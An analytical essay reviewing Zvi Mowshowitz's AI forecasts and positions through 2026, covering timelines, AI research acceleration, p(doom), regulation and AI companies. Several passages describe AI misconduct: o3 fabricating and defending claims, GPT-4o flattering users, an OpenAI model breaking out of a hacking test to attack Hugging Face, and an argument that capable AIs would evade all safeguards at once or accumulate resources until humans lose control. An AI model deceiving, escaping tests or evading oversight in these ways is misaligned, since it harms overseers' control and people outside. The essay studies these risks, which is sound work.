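Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reported that agents could often complete enormous software jobs when a computer could easily check the result and the work needed few new ideas. The post put the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, nearly double its author's earlier estimate.

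AI also made large gains outside software. Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026) quoted a designer of a materials science benchmark who was bewildered by how well models handled some of his hardest tasks, and three weeks later *AI #196* (2026) reported that purchases by AI agents were rising rapidly. The most dramatic gains were in mathematics. The prediction of "big leaps" set no threshold, but it was correct by any reasonable one.

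Adoption and some skills lagged behind. One commentator quoted in AI #193 put adoption at only about half of the Fortune 500, with very low spending, and Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, still met very large firms that did not use coding agents. Mowshowitz had cited slow adoption to explain Amodei's error. He also found AI "remarkably bad" at writing.

Second, he said he did not expect "full High Weirdness" in 2026, though nobody could fully rule it out. He didn't define the phrase, but in 2023 he had used "High Weirdness" for a world so changed that running up debt in advance might pay off. By that standard the forecast was right, since people still had to repay their loans in late 2026. But the year was strange by ordinary standards. In November alone, AI proved one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and a market fall led President Trump to intervene to reinstate the chief executive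 of Nvidia, the chip maker. A reader who had planned for a fairly normal year because of this forecast could fairly complain that it was right mostly because of the word "full".

In October 2025, after OpenAI launched its Sora app as a social network for AI-generated video, Mowshowitz compared it to Google+ and Clubhouse, which had both attracted great interest and then faded. By December he had written of this prediction, "Call looks good", though it was still early to judge. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was shutting the app down.

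### November 2026

In early November 2026, Anthropic warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the definition requires capabilities to be advancing at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI to plausibly be the cause. Mowshowitz called the warning a highly scary sentence to put in an S-1.

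Days later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

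Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) He made only minor changes to his views because, he wrote, "I had already made major ones." He pointed out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. This is an acknowledged update but a vague one, since the quote includes neither his old number nor the date of the change.

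On 18 November, Mowshowitz (2026) gave his new timeline in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slowed progress. He took the milestone from the AI Futures Project. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

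This forecast is not directly comparable with the 2031 one, because an AI could take over AI research before it could do most other intellectual work. Mowshowitz expected the gap between the two to be short, because he thought an AI that could do the research would quickly lead to AI that could do nearly everything. A probability below 50% for 2027 and well above 50% for 2028 implies a median in 2028. His timeline had therefore shortened by two or three years in fourteen months. When he lengthened it in summer 2025, he moved in the wrong direction, though that may have been a sensible response to the evidence he had then.

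Mowshowitz wrote that many of the people now revising their timelines were "fixing their failure to update previously". That partly describes his own record. In September 2025 he had offered large odds against AGI in 2027, but by the time he wrote this he saw a substantial chance that AI that could automate its own research would arrive in 2027.

He was still more cautious than the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that by the end of that year AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive work. Mowshowitz worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) went further and questioned the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. He argued that METR had measured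 only the speed of AI research, and that progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. If he is right, Mowshowitz could be correct about automated researchers and still expect general superintelligence too early.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. He found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and they wrote it in a form a computer can check. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the next day that four separate machine checks had finished without errors.

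Forecasters on Metaculus had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and as recently as July had expected it in the 2040s. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but still well after 2026. Mowshowitz had recently guessed 2031 for AGI, which gave him no particular reason to expect the proof in 2026 either, so the forecasters' miss doesn't improve his own record.

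The proof also led Mowshowitz to discuss market prices again. In a week, a real-money market's probability that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 had jumped from 5% to more than 50%. That problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low and had no strong opinion on the new price. He was more confident that 16% was too high for a verified answer by the end of 2026, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

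## Extinction risk, policy and the AI companies

### Where the 70% comes from

The profile that put Mowshowitz's p(doom) at 60–70% seems to have merged two answers from different years. The 60% appears to come from an August 2023 interview with the podcaster Theo Jaffee. The 70% more clearly dates from soon after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, when Mowshowitz said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?* that his p(doom) "has gone up to 0.7". That September he told The Cognitive Revolution he was leaning higher, but "not enough to move to 0.8". He gave no range on either occasion.

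Mowshowitz gave no definition or deadline either. Most of the futures he described in 2025 end in human extinction, but his list of ways to lose also included rule by a "malignant god emperor", which many people might survive. He knew the definition mattered. In *The Crux List* (2023), he collected the questions that divide people on AI risk, and the first was which worlds count as catastrophic.

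Critics of p(doom) object that two people can both say 40% while imagining different disasters, and that a single number makes the outcome sound fixed when it depends on what people do. Mowshowitz answered the first complaint by claiming little precision. He told Labenz that nobody could justify more than one significant figure, and *The Crux List* called "what happens?" a better question than whether an outcome counts as catastrophic. But rounding to one figure can hide changes in his estimate. Going from 70% to 75%, where he would start rounding up to 80%, raises the odds from 2.33:1 to 3:1, so evidence would have to be about 1.3 times as likely in a doomed world as in a safe one before his stated number changed.

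On the second complaint, he openly treats his number as a forecast of human behaviour. He said in April 2025 that humanity seemed determined to lose even if the technical problems turned out easy. Better decisions would therefore lower the number, and he spends much of his newsletter arguing for them.

He also said the figure would be higher if not for his doubts about his own reasoning and other people's greater optimism. His own arguments alone must therefore imply a figure above 70%. Because his 70% already takes the optimists' views into account, averaging it with their estimates counts those views twice.

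### The argument behind the number

Mowshowitz thought companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results, was making models less aligned, meaning less likely to pursue the goals people intend. His main example in April 2025 was o3, which made things up and then defended them. He thought it was lucky that models misbehaved so openly while they were too weak to do much harm, but he was alarmed that companies released them anyway.

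Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had suggested that many imperfect safeguards might together be enough. Mowshowitz replied that they would all fail at about the same time. If each of five safeguards misses one attack in five and the failures are independent, only about one attack in 3,000 gets past all five. If any attack that gets past one safeguard also gets past the rest, one in five succeeds. He expected something close to the second case, because a capable enough AI would search for a route past every safeguard and would misbehave only when it expected to succeed. He said safeguards might still gain a little time. The outcome depends largely on whether the AIs doing the checking improve as fast as the ones they check, and he gave no evidence on that.

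The other part of the argument applies even if every AI does what its owner wants. In July 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he was already complaining that people treat alignment as "some sort of weird Boolean". In 2025 he explained how people could lose control with no AI coup:

1. An owner who is less capable than an AI gets better results by giving it more freedom and staying out of its decisions.
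2. Some owners free their AIs completely. Mowshowitz guessed that about 10% of people in tech actively want AIs to take over, and he expected others to do it for profit, as some Roman slave owners let slaves earn their freedom.
3. AIs with few restrictions outcompete both restricted AIs and people, and gain a growing share of computing power and other resources.
4. People eventually lack the resources to survive, or the Earth stops being habitable for them.

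In the September version, everyone has AI agents that faithfully serve them. The people whose agents pursue resources hardest end up with everything, and then the agents themselves hold it. This can happen without anyone freeing an AI or losing a fight with one.

The argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth. Pension funds and shareholders already own wealth that more capable people manage for them, and the managers mostly don't take it. Mowshowitz explained this by saying that human agents have short lives, limited attention, social ties and goals that can be satisfied, and that governments restrain them. He expected those limits to weaken or disappear with AI. This is plausible for lifespan and attention but less obvious for government, since people could, while they still hold power, pass laws on what AIs may own. He thought they probably wouldn't, partly because many people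 fear a government strong enough to do it.

He returned to the same argument in August 2026, when Labenz told him that David Dalrymple, a British AI safety researcher known as Davidad, had cut his p(doom) from around 70% to under 5%. Dalrymple thought that training models on written principles made them good, that heavy reinforcement learning made them bad, and that customers would push companies towards the better method. According to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz also put much of his hope in written principles but doubted that customers would insist on them. Many users had loved GPT-4o for its flattery, and they had put up with o3's lies because it was the best reasoning model.

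He added that a 95% chance of alignment would mean only that p(doom) was at least 5%. If a misaligned superintelligence always causes catastrophe, and q is the chance of catastrophe despite alignment, then p(doom) = 0.05 + 0.95q. Someone who accepted the 95% figure and still put p(doom) at 70% would need q to be about 68%. Mowshowitz never claimed a 95% chance of alignment, but the calculation shows how much his estimate could depend on the gradual route. He has offered a story and some analogies for that route, but no separate probability.

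### Whether it moved in 2026

Mowshowitz does not seem to have announced a new p(doom) figure in 2026. Lists of estimates that included other people's numbers from autumn 2026 still had his from September 2025.

On 26 November 2026 Mowshowitz opened AI #196 by giving thanks that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". That is compatible with a 70% chance of doom, which leaves a 30% chance that things turn out well. The remark was also part of a Thanksgiving greeting, in which he thanked the growing number of people rallying to the cause.

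His earlier reasoning suggests that the number should have risen. In April 2025 he said that, apart from uncertainty, his biggest reason for optimism was that superintelligence "might take a while". In September he counted longer timelines as good news, but thought American chip policy and the effects of reinforcement learning outweighed it. By November 2026 his timeline was two or three years shorter than in September 2025, which weakened his main reason for optimism. Growing public concern may have made up for this, but he didn't say how much weight he gave it.

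In that summer's most alarming incident, an OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mowshowitz cared that the model had tried at all, not how far it got. He had long thought an AI might hack its way out of a closed test environment, but he had not expected the environment to have internet access. He admitted, "I did not see that one coming."

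### Regulation and pauses

In April 2023, Mowshowitz wrote in the contents list of *AI #6: Agents of Change* that governments should regulate the uses of AI in the short term and the technology in the long term. By August 2026 he wanted limits on the technology, but he firmly opposed laws about training methods. He argued that governments would be too slow to repeal a bad rule, and that companies would replace a banned method with something probably worse. He preferred strict liability, under which a developer is responsible, even if it wasn't careless, when its AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately.

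Strict liability gives companies a reason to be careful without telling them how. It works poorly for the disaster Mowshowitz fears most, because no company could pay the damages and there might be no survivors to sue. He also suggested preparing to monitor an agreement with China and waiving antitrust rules so that companies could test each other's models and make safety agreements.

He became more specific about when he would support a pause. In April 2025 he mainly hoped that superintelligence would prove hard to build, and he wanted companies to make existing models more useful instead of more intelligent. In August 2026 he named two conditions under which he would support a global pause. One was large-scale automation of AI research, with AI improving itself. The other was a biological or cyber threat that nobody could beat by releasing a better model first.

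He supported this by arguing that each major stage in the history of the universe has taken about a tenth as long as the one before, so anyone who expects twenty more uneventful years has to explain why the pattern would stop. If the pattern held exactly, all future stages together would last a ninth as long as the latest one. But the result depends heavily on which events one counts as stages, and the automation of research is much better evidence.

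By that November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This comes close to meeting his first condition, depending on what "large-scale" means. In AI #197, on 3 December, Mowshowitz wrote that if nobody had a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence, it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build one. He had moved closer to calling for a halt, though his statement was still conditional.

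Pacing is a middle course between full speed and a pause, and means slowing the most advanced development for a time. Mowshowitz asked people to imagine being offered, in 2020, a much lower risk of catastrophe in return for using only models three months behind the best. He thought almost anyone would accept, because they would get the same future three months late. But he didn't think delaying public releases was the right method. Companies could keep using unreleased models to build better ones, building each generation faster than the last, while outsiders knew less about what the companies had. He wanted limits on training runs and on how much computing power unreleased models could use.

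In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Both steps slow development inside the company, as Mowshowitz wanted. Anthropic had also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. By his argument, that pause could widen the gap between what the company has and what the public can see.

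Mowshowitz's first comment, in AI #197, was neutral. He noted that Amodei had listed five things AI legislation needed to include and had described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, so the delay is valuable mostly as a precedent.

### Open models and chips for China

In the newsletter's early years, Mowshowitz used a recurring heading to say that open model weights were unsafe and that nothing could fix this. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a company publishes them, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. His concern was mainly about future models. In April 2025 he said it would be "mostly fine" if everyone in the world had an open version of o3, though he thought serious misuse was not far off. But he thought competing copies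 of an open superintelligence would leave people irrelevant and then dead.

By August 2026 researchers were proposing training methods that would let developers leave dangerous knowledge out of public versions of their models. Mowshowitz doubted that the knowledge would stay out once users trained the models further, and he didn't expect every developer to weaken its product voluntarily. In December he warned that some new AI capabilities might have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models lost their large lead. His position had changed little since the early years, but the future risk he had described was now much closer.

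His view of chip exports was also steady, while his opinion of the Trump administration got worse. He considered computing power America's biggest advantage over China and credited export controls for much of it. At first he thought the administration was handling the controls fairly sensibly, but he turned against its policy in 2025 as David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, gained influence. Sacks argued for selling more Nvidia chips abroad to keep other countries on American technology. Mowshowitz answered that China wanted its own chip industry for national security and would build one regardless of what it could buy. Labenz said he disagreed with Mowshowitz, or was very unsure, about the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

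In September 2025 Mowshowitz warned that the US government might approve sales to China of Nvidia's B30A, a much stronger chip than the H20, unless enough people on the political right objected. By his account, it came very close to doing so that October, before several key people stopped it. In December it allowed sales of the H200, which is weaker than the B30A but far better than the H20. He was right that the controls would loosen further, but his warning about the B30A was conditional, which makes it hard to prove wrong. No event so far has tested his judgement that selling chips raises the risk of extinction.

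### OpenAI and Anthropic

Mowshowitz began with little faith in any of the companies. In March 2023 he called a new OpenAI statement on safety a step forward, but said the core strategy still wouldn't work. The next month, in *AI #7: Free Agency*, he gave "everything the AI labs do" as his example of proposals with no chance of working. A reader complained that he kept putting the companies' efforts in that category or a worse one.

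OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. Within days Mowshowitz described the affair on his blog as a fight for control of the company, while many people assumed the directors were frightened by a technical breakthrough or wanted to slow AI down. He thought Altman had probably provoked the fight by trying to remove a director, Helen Toner, but stressed that outsiders did not know the board's motives.

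Sutskever's testimony, which became public in late 2025, supports much of this. He had sent the independent directors a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Mowshowitz concluded that Sutskever and Murati had driven Altman's dismissal over ordinary business concerns.

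Mowshowitz was right that the fight was about Altman's conduct and control of the company, with AI danger secondary at most. He was less accurate about how it started. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, so Altman's clash with Toner can explain the timing but not the underlying cause. Mowshowitz seems to have misread Sutskever, since two months after Altman's dismissal he gave a 60% chance that Sutskever would keep his post through 2024.

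His distrust of OpenAI grew in 2025 as it went ahead with its December 2024 plan to become a for-profit company. He called the original version potentially one of the biggest thefts in history, because it would take so much from the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. After the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated better terms, he acknowledged that the result could have been much worse, but he still called it theft.

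Anthropic gained more of Mowshowitz's trust, up to a point. In September 2025 he thought that working there was on balance a good idea for someone who wanted to do good, but in August 2026 he said that Claude's record showed the limits of Anthropic's methods. That November, some critics accused the company of "handoverism", meaning that it planned to let AIs take over humanity's future, while Mowshowitz accused it of having no plan at all. A week later he praised an OpenAI post on keeping people in control as "excellent", despite his low opinion of that company.

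### Political forecasts

*AI #7* described a second kind of proposal, a small first step that critics reject because it wouldn't be enough on its own and might slow progress. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare and follow safety plans. He objected that a law limited to the largest models could give the public false security and might hold back innovation. Mowshowitz had described both objections seventeen months earlier, though without naming a bill or a date. He also supported SB 1047, but that was a recommendation, and the veto doesn't show whether it was good advice.

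In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Mowshowitz wrote that the ban had come dangerously close to passing. He could be right despite the lopsided vote, because senators had little reason to keep supporting the ban once it was clear it would lose. But he wrote this after the vote, so it isn't evidence of his skill as a forecaster.

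At the end of 2025 he predicted that AI would "likely be a major topic" in the 2026 midterm elections. It was a topic in some races, such as Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, where Abdul El-Sayed ran on a 22-point AI platform. But a primary candidate's platform is thin evidence that AI mattered much to voters nationally, and "major" could refer to advertising, debates or votes. The forecast was also fairly safe, because a political group backed by the AI industry had already chosen its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill and was running for Congress.

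Mowshowitz made a more testable prediction in August 2026, when he put the chance of a serious biological incident in the next twelve months at roughly 5%, though he didn't define "serious".
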